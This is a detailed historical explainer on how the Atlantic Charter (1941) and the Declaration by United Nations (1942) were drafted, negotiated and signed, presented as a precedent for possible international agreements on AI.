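# The Atlantic Charter and the 1942 Declaration by United Nations: Principles Agreed Before Institutions

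## What were the Atlantic Charter and the Declaration by United Nations?

The Atlantic Charter was a joint statement of eight principles for the postwar world. US President Franklin D. Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill issued it on 14 August 1941, after four days of talks aboard warships off Newfoundland. The Declaration by United Nations, or the 1942 Declaration, was a shorter text dated 1 January 1942. In it, 26 governments fighting the Axis powers (Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners) endorsed the Charter and promised one another that they would keep fighting. Another 21 governments had joined them by March 1945. Neither text set up an institution. The organisation now called the United Nations dates from 1945, and neither the US nor the British government had a design for it in August 1941.

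People who work on AI agreements look back at these texts because many expect governments to negotiate an international agreement on advanced AI. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* treats the founding of the UN as one of the most salient modern precedents. Many of the AI texts that governments have endorsed, including *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), are nonbinding statements of principle, so the texts of 1941 and 1942 are the obvious ones to compare them with.

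### The war in the summer of 1941

By June 1941, Britain had been at war with Germany for nearly two years, and most of its allies on the Continent had fallen. London was full of governments-in-exile, which occupiers had driven out but other states still recognised. On 12 June, representatives of eight such governments met at St James's Palace with those of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and General Charles de Gaulle, leader of the Free French. A press report, *Fourteen Allies Vow to Fight Until Victory Is Won*, carried the text of their resolutions. They resolved to fight on and help one another to the utmost. They saw no prospect of a settled peace while Germany and its associates coerced or threatened free peoples. They held that an enduring peace required free peoples to cooperate willingly, in a world where all might enjoy "economic and social security".

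Ten days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which then became Britain's ally. By August German forces were advancing in Russia, and the Battle of the Atlantic, the fight over Britain's sea supplies, was "raging furiously", according to the United Nations' *The Story of the Charter*.

The United States was neutral but not impartial. Roosevelt had told voters in 1940 that their boys would not go "into any foreign wars", but that same year he traded 50 destroyers to Britain for leases on British bases. The Lend-Lease Act of 11 March 1941 went much further, allowing him to sell, lend, lease or otherwise hand over arms to any country whose defence he judged vital to that of the United States. The act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Lend-Lease Act (1941)*, did not authorise the navy to escort convoys or American ships to enter combat areas.

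The FDR Library's *Atlantic Conference* describes the Charter as a statement of the war aims of two countries, "one technically neutral and the other at war". War aims are what a government says it is fighting for, including the peace it wants afterwards. The Charter was odd because Roosevelt was announcing his before his country had joined the fighting, but this was its attraction for Churchill. British Foreign Office historians judge in the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2021) that a public link between British war aims and American aspirations mattered more to him than his doubts about particular points.

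The world already had a permanent body for keeping the peace, the League of Nations, but few people still believed in it. The League had opened in 1920 without the United States, because President Woodrow Wilson could not win the two-thirds Senate vote needed for membership. The *Historical overview of the League of Nations* credits it with some early successes in peacefully settling disputes, between Sweden and Finland and between Greece and Bulgaria. But it failed to deal with Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. Germany left in 1933. The Soviet Union, which was a member only briefly according to OUPblog, attacked Finland in 1939 and became the only member the League ever expelled. Of the three powers that were to lead the wartime coalition, only Britain still belonged.

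People drew different conclusions from the League's failure. According to the Churchill Archive's *The Birth of the United Nations*, a common argument was that the members had failed more than the League had, because they refused to act together. Gladwyn Jebb, the Foreign Office official who led British planning for a successor, thought the League's design was nearly perfect: "The only trouble about it was that it wouldn't work." He explained, in a passage quoted by van der Merwe and Hadshar, that the great powers had never agreed on certain essentials, and that no machinery could work until they did.

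### The eight points of the Charter

Roosevelt published the text in his *Statement on the Atlantic Charter Meeting with Prime Minister Churchill* (1941), underneath several paragraphs about munitions and supplies.

The first three points of the Atlantic Charter are about territory and self-government. Britain and the United States seek no gains, "territorial or other". They want no border changes that go against the freely expressed wishes of the people concerned. They respect the right of all peoples to choose their own form of government and wish to see self-government restored to those who have lost it by force.

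Points four and five are economic. The two governments will try to help all states, including defeated ones, gain equal access to trade and raw materials, though only "with due respect for their existing obligations". They also want all nations to work together for better labour standards, economic advancement and social security.

The remaining three points concern security. The two leaders hope that the destruction of Nazi tyranny will be followed by a peace in which every nation can live safely inside its borders and everyone can live free from "fear and want" (point six). This peace should also leave the seas open to all (point seven). Under point eight, all nations must eventually give up the use of force. Until there is "a wider and permanent system of general security", nations that threaten aggression must disarm, and Britain and the United States will encourage measures that reduce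 the cost of armaments for everyone else. The phrase about general security is the closest the Charter comes to mentioning a postwar organisation.

Most of the verbs in the Atlantic Charter express a wish or an opinion. The two countries "seek", "desire", "respect", "hope" and "believe". They say what they will do only twice. In point four they "will endeavor" to widen access to trade, and at the end of point eight they "will likewise aid and encourage" measures that lighten the burden of armaments.

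The Charter's eight points also omitted freedom of religion and freedom of information. A week later, Roosevelt (1941) said in *Message of President Roosevelt to the Congress* that the principles included both "of necessity".

### What the 1942 Declaration added

Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and by the end of the month the United States was fighting Japan, Germany and Italy. A coalition already at war therefore issued the 1942 Declaration. *Declaration by United Nations* (1942), as printed in the Department of State Bulletin, has three parts.

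In the Declaration's preamble, the governments state that they have "subscribed to a common program of purposes and principles", namely the Atlantic Charter. They say they are fighting because they believe only complete victory can protect life, liberty and independence, secure religious freedom, and preserve human rights and justice at home and abroad. The preamble thus added religious freedom, one of the two freedoms Roosevelt had read into the Charter, and the phrase "human rights", which does not appear in the Charter.

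Next come two pledges:

1. Each government will use its full resources, military or economic, against those members of the Tripartite Pact, and the countries that had joined it, "with which such government is at war".
2. Each government will cooperate with the other signatories and will not make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies.

The Tripartite Pact was the alliance that Germany, Italy and Japan signed in Berlin on 27 September 1940. Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Croatia joined it later. The qualification at the end of the first pledge meant that a signatory made no promise to act against an Axis country it was not fighting.

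The Declaration's last clause allowed other nations to adhere, that is, join after the first signatories, if they were giving, or might give, "material assistance and contributions in the struggle for victory over Hitlerism". Mexico was the first to do so, in June 1942.

Both pledges in the Declaration concern the war, although the preamble looks ahead to the peace. The Declaration does not refer to a future organisation or even repeat the Charter's phrase about general security, though its signatories endorsed the Charter as a whole.

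### Declarations, treaties and executive agreements

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. A state that breaks one is legally responsible and may face claims for reparation or lawful countermeasures. American lawyers also use the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president may ratify only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) reports that treaties in this second sense have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era.

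Nearly all the rest are executive agreements. These bind the United States internationally as treaties do, but the president concludes them without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The authority to conclude them can come from a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers.

A nonbinding declaration creates no legal duty, but it can still affect what governments do. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, point out that much of international law depends on reciprocity and reputation, which also give governments reasons to keep nonbinding promises. A declaration can also lead to a treaty, as declarations on the Baltic Sea in 1988 and 1992 led to a binding convention on its marine environment.

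The forms are harder to tell apart than to define. Some lawyers look mainly at what the parties intended, others at the wording and context, and governments sometimes disagree about the status of a text they have both accepted. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Iran insisted it was binding. In 1941 the categories were even less clear. Bradley and colleagues trace a long American argument over whether some presidential agreements bound the nation or only the administration that made them.

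The Atlantic Charter is relatively easy to classify. Roosevelt announced it on his own authority, and the United States treated it as nonbinding. He sent the text to Congress "for the information of the Congress and for the record" without asking for a vote. Its eight points also contain none of the words "shall", "agree" and "undertake", which the State Department now advises officials to avoid when drafting nonbinding documents. The 1942 Declaration is harder to classify because its signatories made pledges and Britain published it in its official Treaty Series, as the UK Foreign Office's *Declaration by United Nations* (1942).

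Congress has since tightened disclosure rules. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement. A 2022 amendment extended this requirement to nonbinding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. A president who issued a statement like the Atlantic Charter today would probably have to report it, along with the legal authority for it.

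### Two meanings of "United Nations"

Roosevelt suggested the name "United Nations", and the 1942 Declaration was the first official document to use it. At that point it meant the governments that had signed the Declaration, which had no shared headquarters, staff or budget. When Roosevelt, Churchill and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin spoke at Tehran in 1943 of the responsibility resting on "all the United Nations", they meant this coalition. The "United Nations conference" that they called at Yalta in 1945 was also a meeting of the coalition, held to prepare the charter of the future organisation.

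The delegates to that conference, in San Francisco, adopted the name for the new organisation as a tribute to Roosevelt, who had died two weeks before the conference opened. The United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* records that the decision was unanimous. It is simplest to use the abbreviation "UN" only for the organisation.

The UN's 51 original members were the 47 governments that had signed the 1942 Declaration, plus Denmark, Argentina, Belarus and Ukraine. Denmark had not signed only because it was occupied and had no free government able to do so.

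### From St James's Palace to San Francisco

Most of these dates come from the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*.

- 12 June 1941, St James's Palace declaration: Britain, four Commonwealth countries, eight governments-in-exile and the Free French promise to fight on and to work together in war and peace.
- 14 August 1941, Atlantic Charter: Roosevelt and Churchill publish their eight principles.
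- 24 September 1941, second St James's Palace meeting: the Soviet Union, the same eight governments-in-exile and de Gaulle adhere to the Charter's principles.
- 1 January 1942, Declaration by United Nations: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China sign, and 22 other governments follow the next day.
- 30 October 1943, Moscow Declaration: the same four powers recognise the need for a "general international organization", the planners' phrase for a permanent body open to all peace-loving states and charged with keeping the peace. No earlier official document had expressly mentioned one.
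- 28 November to 1 December 1943, Tehran Conference: Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin meet and repeat their intention to work together after the war.
- 1 to 22 July 1944, Bretton Woods Conference: delegates agree on the postwar financial order, including what would become the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.
- 21 August to 7 October 1944, Dumbarton Oaks Conference: officials of the four powers, meeting in Washington, draft proposals for the organisation.
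- 4 to 11 February 1945, Yalta Conference: Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settle how the Security Council will vote and call a conference to write the charter.
- 25 April to 26 June 1945, San Francisco Conference: delegates of 50 countries negotiate the UN Charter and sign it on the last day. Poland signs later, and the UN Charter takes effect on 24 October.

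## How was the Atlantic Charter drafted, and why did it not promise an international organisation?

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the text of the Atlantic Charter between Sunday 10 August 1941 and the early afternoon of Tuesday 12 August. They met in Placentia Bay, Newfoundland, aboard the American cruiser *Augusta* and the British battleship *Prince of Wales*. Sumner Welles, the US Under Secretary of State, and Sir Alexander Cadogan, the most senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, did most of the drafting.

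Both sides kept records, so the drafting can be traced almost phrase by phrase. Churchill (1941) sent his War Cabinet a memorandum on 20 August that included the main drafts, and Welles wrote up each conversation on the day. The two men mostly agree about who proposed what, but less about how the other side reacted, and each was writing for his own government. When the Foreign Office (1941) forwarded a British record of the talks to the embassy in Washington, it passed on a warning that the record showed the discussions "as seen from our angle" and that the Americans must not see it.

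### What each leader wanted from the meeting

Churchill most wanted the United States to enter the war, though he probably knew this was too much to expect, according to *A Synchrony of the Atlantic Conference August 1941* (Dropkin, 1997), a day-by-day compilation of documents and press reports. Short of that, he wanted arms, above all bombers, and a strong American warning to Japan. On 10 August he gave Roosevelt a draft of the warning. The United States would warn Japan that any further encroachment in the south-west Pacific would compel American countermeasures, even at the risk of war. Roosevelt would also state that he intended to ask Congress for authority to aid any third power that Japan then attacked.

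Roosevelt wanted a public statement about the peace, partly to protect himself against secret treaties. Britain's secret agreements with its allies in the First World War had caused trouble in the United States when they came out, and in the summer of 1941 there were rumours that Britain was making such promises again, for example that Yugoslavia would get Trieste. On 14 July Roosevelt told Churchill that it was "much too early for any of us to make any commitments", in a message reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *The Atlantic Charter (1941)*. He asked Churchill to state publicly that Britain had made no postwar promises about "territories, populations or economies". Churchill had not done so by the time they met. A joint declaration that disclaimed territorial gains would partly serve the same purpose.

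Roosevelt was also worried about the isolationists, Americans who wanted to keep their country out of foreign wars and alliances. On 11 August he proposed to announce, along with the declaration, that the military talks had involved no future commitments beyond what the Lend-Lease Act allowed. Churchill objected that this would dishearten people in the occupied countries. They settled this disagreement, as they did several later ones, by omitting the disputed point. The announcement would mention only the supply of arms under Lend-Lease, and if anyone asked, Roosevelt could reply that they had discussed nothing else.

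### The drafts of 10 to 12 August

Churchill credited Roosevelt with the idea of a joint declaration. Some historians have claimed that Welles brought a draft from Washington, but *Economic diplomacy at the Atlantic Conference* (Dobson, 1984) reports that a researcher with access to Welles's papers found no such draft among them. The British wrote the first draft. Dropkin thinks Roosevelt planned this because he feared that an American draft would attack colonialism and trade discrimination so openly that the conference might fail.

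Cadogan wrote this first draft, Churchill revised it, and they handed it over on Sunday 10 August. Welles (1941) copied out its five points in full in *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 10 Aug 1941*. The disclaimer of territorial gains, the principle that borders should follow the wishes of the people concerned, and the right of peoples to choose their government reached the final text almost unchanged. The rest was cut or substantially reworded. The third point also said that the two countries were "only concerned to defend" freedom of speech and thought. The fourth promised efforts towards a fair distribution of essential produce, within and between countries. The fifth looked forward to a peace that would provide security "by effective international organisation".

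Welles rewrote the draft the same day. According to Dropkin, he left out the words about defending free speech because they suggested a guarantee that the United States could honour only by going to war. He and Roosevelt thought the promise about produce meaningless, so Welles replaced it with a pledge to remove trade discrimination. Late in the afternoon, Roosevelt cut Welles's version further. He found the preamble too warlike, so he removed Churchill's statement that the two leaders had met "to resolve and concert the means" of protecting their countries against German aggression, and kept only the fact that they had met. He also shortened the trade point, struck out the promise of an international organisation, and added a new point on giving up force and disarming aggressors.

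The leaders met aboard the *Augusta* at 11 a.m. on Monday to consider the revised text, which now had seven points. It included a new wish to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force. Churchill proposed adding "sovereign rights and" before "self-government". Governments would later dispute how widely this clause applied. Most of the morning's argument was about trade and security.

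One of the final eight points came from London. The War Cabinet met at 1.45 a.m. on Tuesday to consider the text Churchill had telegraphed, and asked for a new paragraph on labour standards, economic advancement and social security. Roosevelt accepted it readily, and Churchill told the War Cabinet on 19 August that the President had been very pleased with it (War Cabinet, 1941). The St James's Palace declaration had already raised the idea in June.

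### How an organisation became a "system of general security"

The phrase about international organisation went through five versions in five days.

| Date | Who wrote it | Wording on a postwar organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August, morning | Cadogan and Churchill | Peace "by effective international organisation" |
| 10 August, afternoon | Welles | The same phrase |
| 11 August, morning | Welles, on Roosevelt's instructions | None |
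| 11 August, afternoon | Churchill | "pending the establishment of a wider and more permanent system of general security" |
| 14 August, as published | The two governments, by telephone | The same, without "more" |

On Monday morning Churchill asked whether Roosevelt would agree to restore some reference to an effective international organisation. According to Welles's record of the meeting, which the U.S. Department of State later published, Roosevelt refused, partly because he thought such a statement would create suspicion and opposition in the United States. He also opposed creating a new Assembly of the League of Nations, the body in which all its members had seats, at least until an international police force made up of the United States and Britain had been at work for some time. Churchill warned that "extreme internationalists" would object. Roosevelt replied that the time had come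 to be realistic, and Churchill said he agreed.

Churchill gave his colleagues a softer account, which left out Roosevelt's refusal. He wrote that he had accepted Roosevelt's text but had pointed out that opinion in England would be disappointed if it stated no intention of setting up an organisation. In both versions, Churchill based his argument on public opinion at home, not on a conviction that the peace depended on an organisation. Cadogan seems to have cared more about having one. He told Welles that afternoon that Churchill was perhaps exaggerating the opposition he would meet from supporters of the League. But Cadogan thought it would be tragic for the declaration to deal only with the period just after the war and ignore the organisation that would have to follow.

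By then Churchill had an amendment that kept Roosevelt's sentence on disarming aggressors but added that the arrangement would apply "pending the establishment of a wider and more permanent system of general security". Welles liked it but did not know whether the President would. *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 11 Aug 1941* (Welles, 1941) records that Roosevelt accepted it "without question".

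Roosevelt turned down a reference to an international organisation before lunch, but a few hours later he accepted one to a permanent system of general security. The new wording suited him better than the old, and arguably better than saying nothing. He told Welles it made clear that there would have to be a transition after the war, and that the permanent organisation would come only when this "experimental period" was over, which was his own plan. The new wording also avoided the word "organisation", which recalled Woodrow Wilson and the League, and did not mention American membership of anything.

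Roosevelt's own doubts about a new League probably counted for as much as the isolationists' in keeping the promise of an international organisation out of the Charter. Fear of the isolationists is the usual explanation, and Roosevelt gave it himself. The Council on Foreign Relations describes him as wary of getting ahead of Congress and the public. But he was willing to take a risk with the isolationists for a policy he believed in. Welles warned him the same afternoon that another part of the same point was more likely to cause trouble. If a great power publicly called the disarmament of aggressors "essential", Welles said, people would infer that it meant to act, and isolationists would claim that Roosevelt was ready to go to war to disarm Germany, Japan or even the Soviet Union. Roosevelt kept the word. He thought most Americans would see the realism of the clause and support it enthusiastically.

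Welles pressed Roosevelt on those doubts too. He had been discouraged to hear Roosevelt say, as he understood it, that nothing could be more futile than bringing back a body like the League Assembly. If Britain and the United States were to police the world, Welles argued, the smaller countries would need somewhere to air complaints and make recommendations, and an assembly would be the best "safety valve". Roosevelt said he agreed, and had meant only that no such body could exercise the League's old powers during the transition. Welles added that the Latin American republics, Norway and the Netherlands could not be shut out of the policing. Roosevelt thought they could join "ostensibly", since none of them had the means to contribute much.

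None of this is in the Charter. The published clause does not specify what kind of system would replace the two policemen, who would belong to it, who would decide that the transition was over, or whether the United States would join. In the British draft, both countries "seek" a peace secured by international organisation. In the final text, they believe that aggressors must be disarmed, and the system of general security appears only in a subordinate phrase about timing. The phrase presupposes that somebody will establish the system, but neither government says that it will try.

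The two governments deleted the word "more" in a last round of changes, agreed by telephone through the British embassy in Washington. Churchill noted in a footnote that this was the only change that was not purely verbal, but he did not explain why. A "more permanent" system could be any arrangement that outlasted the Anglo-American police force. Deleting "more" made the clause slightly stronger because the system now had to be permanent.

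### The trade clause

The argument over point four was longer and sharper because it affected an existing policy. At Ottawa in 1932, Britain and the Dominions (self-governing Commonwealth countries like Canada and Australia) had agreed to charge lower tariffs on one another's goods than on foreign goods. The United States wanted to end this system, known as "imperial preference". On Monday morning the American draft promised efforts to give all peoples access to markets and raw materials "without discrimination and on equal terms".

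Churchill immediately asked whether the clause applied to the Ottawa agreements. Welles replied that of course it did, since the administration had been working for nine years to remove such trade barriers, but that a promise to "endeavor" created no immediate contractual obligation. Roosevelt argued that the clause would assure ordinary Germans and Italians of a fair economic chance after the war.

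Churchill said that he had always opposed the Ottawa agreements on imperial preference, but that he could not sign away the Dominions' interests without consulting them, which would take at least a week. That was too long for Roosevelt, who hoped to publish the declaration on Thursday. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, said it was inconceivable that such a matter should delay the declaration, and suggested that Welles and Cadogan reword the clause. Welles resisted, saying that the issue was a "vital principle" and that further changes would destroy the clause's value.

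Churchill asked for three changes, and got them all:

- "with due respect for their existing obligations" went in near the beginning,
- "without discrimination" came out,
- "markets" became "trade".

The two sides described this bargain differently. Churchill told the War Cabinet that Roosevelt had been "somewhat reluctant" to agree. But according to Welles, Roosevelt thought the new wording better than anything he had expected Churchill to concede, and it was well above the minimum he had told Welles to accept, so Churchill could have pushed the Americans further. His colleagues in London wanted him to, and sent a revised version of point four. Churchill put it to Roosevelt at noon on Tuesday but dropped it when the President preferred the wording they had already agreed. A second telegram explaining the Cabinet's misgivings reached Churchill, by his own account, only after the text was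 final. He assured his colleagues that the words about existing obligations governed the whole paragraph and protected Britain's position well enough.

Dobson calls the outcome a diplomatic defeat for the United States and blames Welles's injudicious proposals for part of it. He also argues that Churchill evaded full consultation with his Cabinet and ignored some of its advice, which made the American defeat less serious than it would otherwise have been. The charge of evasion is contested and depends heavily on the timing of telegrams during a few hours on 12 August. But the order of events in Churchill's own memorandum supports part of Dobson's point, because it shows that Churchill closed the deal before he had heard his Cabinet's full case.

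The compromise caused trouble within days. On 25 August Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, complained that newspapers in both countries were unsure what the words about existing obligations meant. Some took them to mean that the Ottawa agreements and the American tariff would stay as they were. In telegrams collected in *Messages between Hull and Winant* (Hull and Winant, 1941), he warned that the victims of the Axis would lose heart if they saw point four as "in reality an empty promise". He wanted both governments to announce that they would respect existing obligations only while these remained in force, and that they meant to reduce or eliminate trade preferences. Roosevelt approved the proposal.

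John Winant, the US ambassador in London, took Hull's proposed statement to Churchill and Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary. He reported on 1 September that both men sympathised but would not agree to Hull's language. They would have to consult the Dominions, which might refuse, and they feared an open split among Conservative members of Parliament. Churchill offered a milder formula about "harmful restrictions". Winant noted that the wording of point four "as it stands is acceptable to all parties concerned", and advised Washington to wait. Hull gave up the public statement on 9 September but told Winant to keep pressing the British in private. The dispute continued in the negotiations over the Lend-Lease agreement, which eventually addressed it in Article VII.

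### What the vague wording bought, and what it cost

One benefit of the vague wording was speed. Churchill received Roosevelt's revised draft on Monday morning, and the final text was published on Thursday. If the trade clause had named imperial preference, the Dominions would have needed to approve it, and news of the meeting would have come out without a declaration.

The vague version of the security clause was probably the only one available. Roosevelt had refused a plain reference to an international organisation, and the alternative on Monday morning was a text with no reference at all. Churchill found words that Roosevelt could read as a postponement and that gave Cadogan his mention of what would come after the transition. Churchill told the Cabinet that the last paragraph was a "plain and bold intimation" that the United States would join Britain in policing the world after the war.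 He could say this because he had heard Roosevelt talk about a joint police force, but a reader would have struggled to find that meaning in the published text.

The wording also left Roosevelt free to change his mind. By 1944 he was backing the UN, without having to disown anything in the Charter. Planners also found the phrase useful, and an American draft of 1943, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Roosevelt Papers*, repeated it almost word for word.

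The Charter's wording did not bind either government to very much. A small country reading point eight in August 1941 could not have told whether it would get a seat in the future system or only protection from two great powers. The trade clause caused problems sooner. Roosevelt and Churchill had not settled their disagreement over trade, and the wording that allowed them to publish the Charter also allowed each side to go on believing that it had conceded nothing. When Hull tried to clarify the text two weeks later, he could not do so without reopening the argument, which the British were even less keen to have in Parliament than they had been during the shipboard talks.

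No government had a settled plan for a postwar organisation in August 1941, so the gap in point eight left the decision open. On trade, however, both governments already had policies, and these conflicted. Vague wording could postpone that conflict but gave neither government a reason to change its policy.

### First reactions, and the "flop"

The White House and Attlee, Churchill's deputy, announced the untitled declaration on 14 August. According to Dropkin, the name "Atlantic Charter" first appeared that day in an editorial in the British *Daily Herald*, which called the text "a prelude to peace aims, not a complete statement".

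Early press reports were mostly favourable. The Evening Post's *Britain and U.S.A* (1941), from New Zealand, described a warm reception in the United States and the Empire. United Press' *The Atlantic Charter (1941)* reported a divided Congress, where the administration's leaders praised the declaration warmly and some opponents of intervention attacked it as another step towards war. In Berlin, officials dismissed the meeting as a "propaganda bluff". Roosevelt played down the military side. The Michigan Daily's *FDR Claims War Is No Closer Now Than Before Trip* (1941) reported his assurance on 16 August that the United States was no nearer to war than when he had sailed.

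The news disappointed many people in Britain, who hoped that the meeting had brought the United States closer to war. The historian David Reynolds titled his 1994 essay on British policy and the meeting *The Atlantic "Flop"*. A good deal of evidence supports this verdict. Churchill did not get a declaration of war or a promise of one. Roosevelt declined to say that he would ask Congress for authority to fight alongside Britain if Japan attacked. He did agree to end a message to the Japanese ambassador with Churchill's warning about countermeasures, but when Churchill asked for a copy before leaving, the Americans told him that nobody had drafted it yet.

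The mood in Britain worsened over the following weeks. On 1 September Winant reported "a growing restlessness in England" and said people were beginning to feel that the Americans were slow about coming in. Churchill had seen this danger and told the War Cabinet he had warned Roosevelt that he could not answer for the consequences if Russia had to sue for peace and, by the spring, the British had lost hope that the United States would enter the war.

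The main evidence that the meeting was not a "flop" is naval. By 1 September the US Navy was to be escorting convoys between North America and Iceland, which would free 52 British destroyers and corvettes for other routes. Churchill also told the Cabinet, in remarks kept out of the ordinary minutes, that Roosevelt had said he would wage war without declaring it and would become more and more provocative. By Churchill's account, American escorts had orders to attack any U-boat that showed itself, even one 200 or 300 miles from the convoy, and Roosevelt would look for an "incident" to justify opening hostilities. Churchill had every reason to encourage his colleagues, and his account is hard to reconcile with what Roosevelt was telling reporters, but the US Navy did escort convoys. The New York Review of Books describes these and other decisions as "confirmed and widened" at the meeting, which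 is about right, because Churchill noted that the convoy plan had been worked out beforehand.

Churchill thought it "astonishing" that a neutral country should put its name to a declaration about the final destruction of Nazi tyranny, and said that in ordinary times such words would imply warlike action. Others valued the occasion more than the wording. In a letter of congratulation on 18 August, which opens Borgwardt's *A New Deal for the World*, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter told Roosevelt, "We live by symbols". Churchill's broadcast of 24 August similarly treated the unity of the English-speaking peoples as the main point of the meeting, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). The UK government's historians accept that there was more symbolism than substance, but think the symbolism helped build a close working relationship that lasted for the rest of the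 war.

Reynolds's word is fair if the meeting is judged by what Churchill most wanted, which was American entry into the war. Neither the meeting nor an incident in the Atlantic brought the United States in. Japan's attack in December did, and within a month Churchill and Roosevelt were drafting together again, now as allies.

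## What did governments take on, and what did they gain, by signing the 1942 Declaration?

A government that signed the 1942 Declaration promised to put its full resources into the war and not to make a separate peace. In return, it joined a public list of allies. The list brought few practical benefits until February 1945, when Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin used it to decide whom to invite to the San Francisco conference. The officials who argued over the names in December 1941 could not have known that they were choosing founding members of the UN.

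### From the first draft to the Soviet amendments

The State Department had a draft by 14 December 1941, a week after Pearl Harbor and eight days before Churchill reached Washington. A one-line summary in the department's *List of Papers* describes it as a pledge by the United States, Britain, China, the Netherlands and other governments to use their full resources against the Axis and make no separate peace. The summary of the next draft, dated 19 December, is the first to mention the Soviet Union and the Atlantic Charter. If these summaries cover the main points of each draft, the Declaration began as a war pact and the Charter's principles were added in the second draft.

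The British War Cabinet considered the proposal first at its meeting on 24 December, according to the catalogue of The National Archives (1941) in London. The British redraft, *Draft Joint Declaration*, named 16 governments and contained pledges to use full resources until the Axis forces were "finally defeated", to coordinate military efforts fully, and to make no separate peace. It also listed "social security" among the things that victory would protect, a subject on which the War Cabinet had added a point to the Atlantic Charter in August. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, noted in a message in the Foreign Office files that the draft otherwise followed one of Roosevelt's texts almost exactly.

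Roosevelt sent his comments to the State Department on 27 December. *Memorandum by Mr. Carlton Savage* (Savage, 1941) describes how Savage, Hull, Welles and a fourth official worked the changes into a new draft that afternoon. They also added a clause allowing other nations to join if they were giving, or might give, material help towards defeating the members of the Tripartite Pact.

By 28 December the text was close to its final form. The version that Casey, Australia's minister in Washington, cabled home (*Mr R G Casey, Minister to the United States*) already contained "human rights" and "religious freedom". It also limited each government's effort to the Axis countries "with which such Government is at war". This suited the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany but had signed a neutrality pact with Japan in April 1941. The Americans had apparently included the limit before they heard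 from Moscow.

Roosevelt gave the draft to Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet ambassador, on the evening of 27 December. *Memorandum by Mr. Savage* records that Litvinov brought his government's amendments to Hull at 12.30 on 29 December. Moscow had planned to issue a separate statement, possibly because it assumed the joint text was already circulating for signature.

The most important Soviet change was to the promise about a separate peace. The earlier draft had obliged each government to continue the war against "the common enemies or any of them" and to make no separate armistice or peace with them. After the change, governments promised only to make no separate armistice or peace with "the enemies". In a note of 31 December, *Summary of Foreign Office redraft of the allied "Joint Declaration"* (1941), British officials objected that the new wording could bind Britain and the United States not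 to make peace with Japan without Soviet consent, while the Soviet Union had no duty to treat Japan as an enemy. They also disliked the word "Hitlerism" in the clause on joining, since many signatories were fighting Japan. But the State Department had warned them that if they persisted, Litvinov might have to consult Moscow, which might then make difficulties of its own, and the Soviet wording stayed.

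| | British redraft | American draft, 27–28 December | Signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resources | Against "the Axis forces of conquest" until their final defeat | Against the Tripartite Pact countries with which the government is at war | The same |
| Working together | "Full coordination" of military effort | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Peace | Continue the war; no separate peace with "the common enemies or any of them" | The same, and no separate armistice | No separate armistice or peace with "the enemies" |
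| Who may join | Any government that wishes to | Nations helping to defeat the Tripartite Pact | Nations helping in the struggle against "Hitlerism" |

"Social security" had also disappeared. The Americans had probably dropped it, since it was already missing from Casey's text of 28 December, although the British note attributed the omission to the Soviets.

Roosevelt had to work harder for "religious freedom". He raised it with Litvinov at lunch on 27 December. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this meeting relies on later accounts, because its editors found no official record. Litvinov thought that Moscow would object to the phrase, though it might accept "freedom of conscience". According to the diary of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, Roosevelt told his Cabinet on 2 January that the draft had first said "freedom of religion", and that Litvinov gave way when Roosevelt reversed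 the words. This story may be simplified. In a memorandum to Hull on the afternoon of 27 December, Roosevelt was already predicting that Litvinov would accept "religious freedom", so any reversal must have come very early.

### Who could sign

Much of the correspondence in the last week of December was about the list of signatories. The 16 governments in the British redraft were those fighting the Axis or driven out by it. The final list added India and nine Central American and Caribbean republics that had declared war but were not fighting. One American draft left out Czechoslovakia and Luxembourg, but both were restored after Eden complained on 29 December.

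The British also wanted the Dominions listed directly after Britain among the signatories, to show that the Commonwealth was acting together. Canada objected strongly and preferred alphabetical order. The signed text lists the four great powers first and the other countries alphabetically.

The British redraft left out India because the War Cabinet had decided against including it. The official who sent the redraft to Churchill thought this was a mistake. In *Covering note to a re-draft of the Joint Declaration* (1941), he pointed out that India had signed the Treaty of Versailles separately. The Viceroy, Britain's representative in India, also wanted India to take part, but with the assent of his council.

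The Free French were the hardest case. They had adhered to the Charter's principles in September alongside the governments-in-exile, and their troops were fighting in Libya. But de Gaulle's movement was not a government, and the United States still had diplomatic relations with France's Vichy government, which was collaborating with Germany. On 24 December Free French forces had also seized St Pierre and Miquelon, two French islands off Newfoundland, a seizure that Hull called "a mess beyond question". British officials thought it illogical to exclude people who had been fighting Germany for more than two years while including countries that were unlikely ever to do much fighting.

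Roosevelt ruled that the Free French could not be original signatories. Millar (1941), in *Possible ammendments to Allied Joint Declaration*, proposed for the British embassy that the last clause allow "nations or authorities" to join, so that the Free French could do so immediately after the original signatories. Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the extra words with Litvinov over lunch on 1 January. Litvinov said he could not accept them without asking Moscow, and the two leaders did not want to wait.

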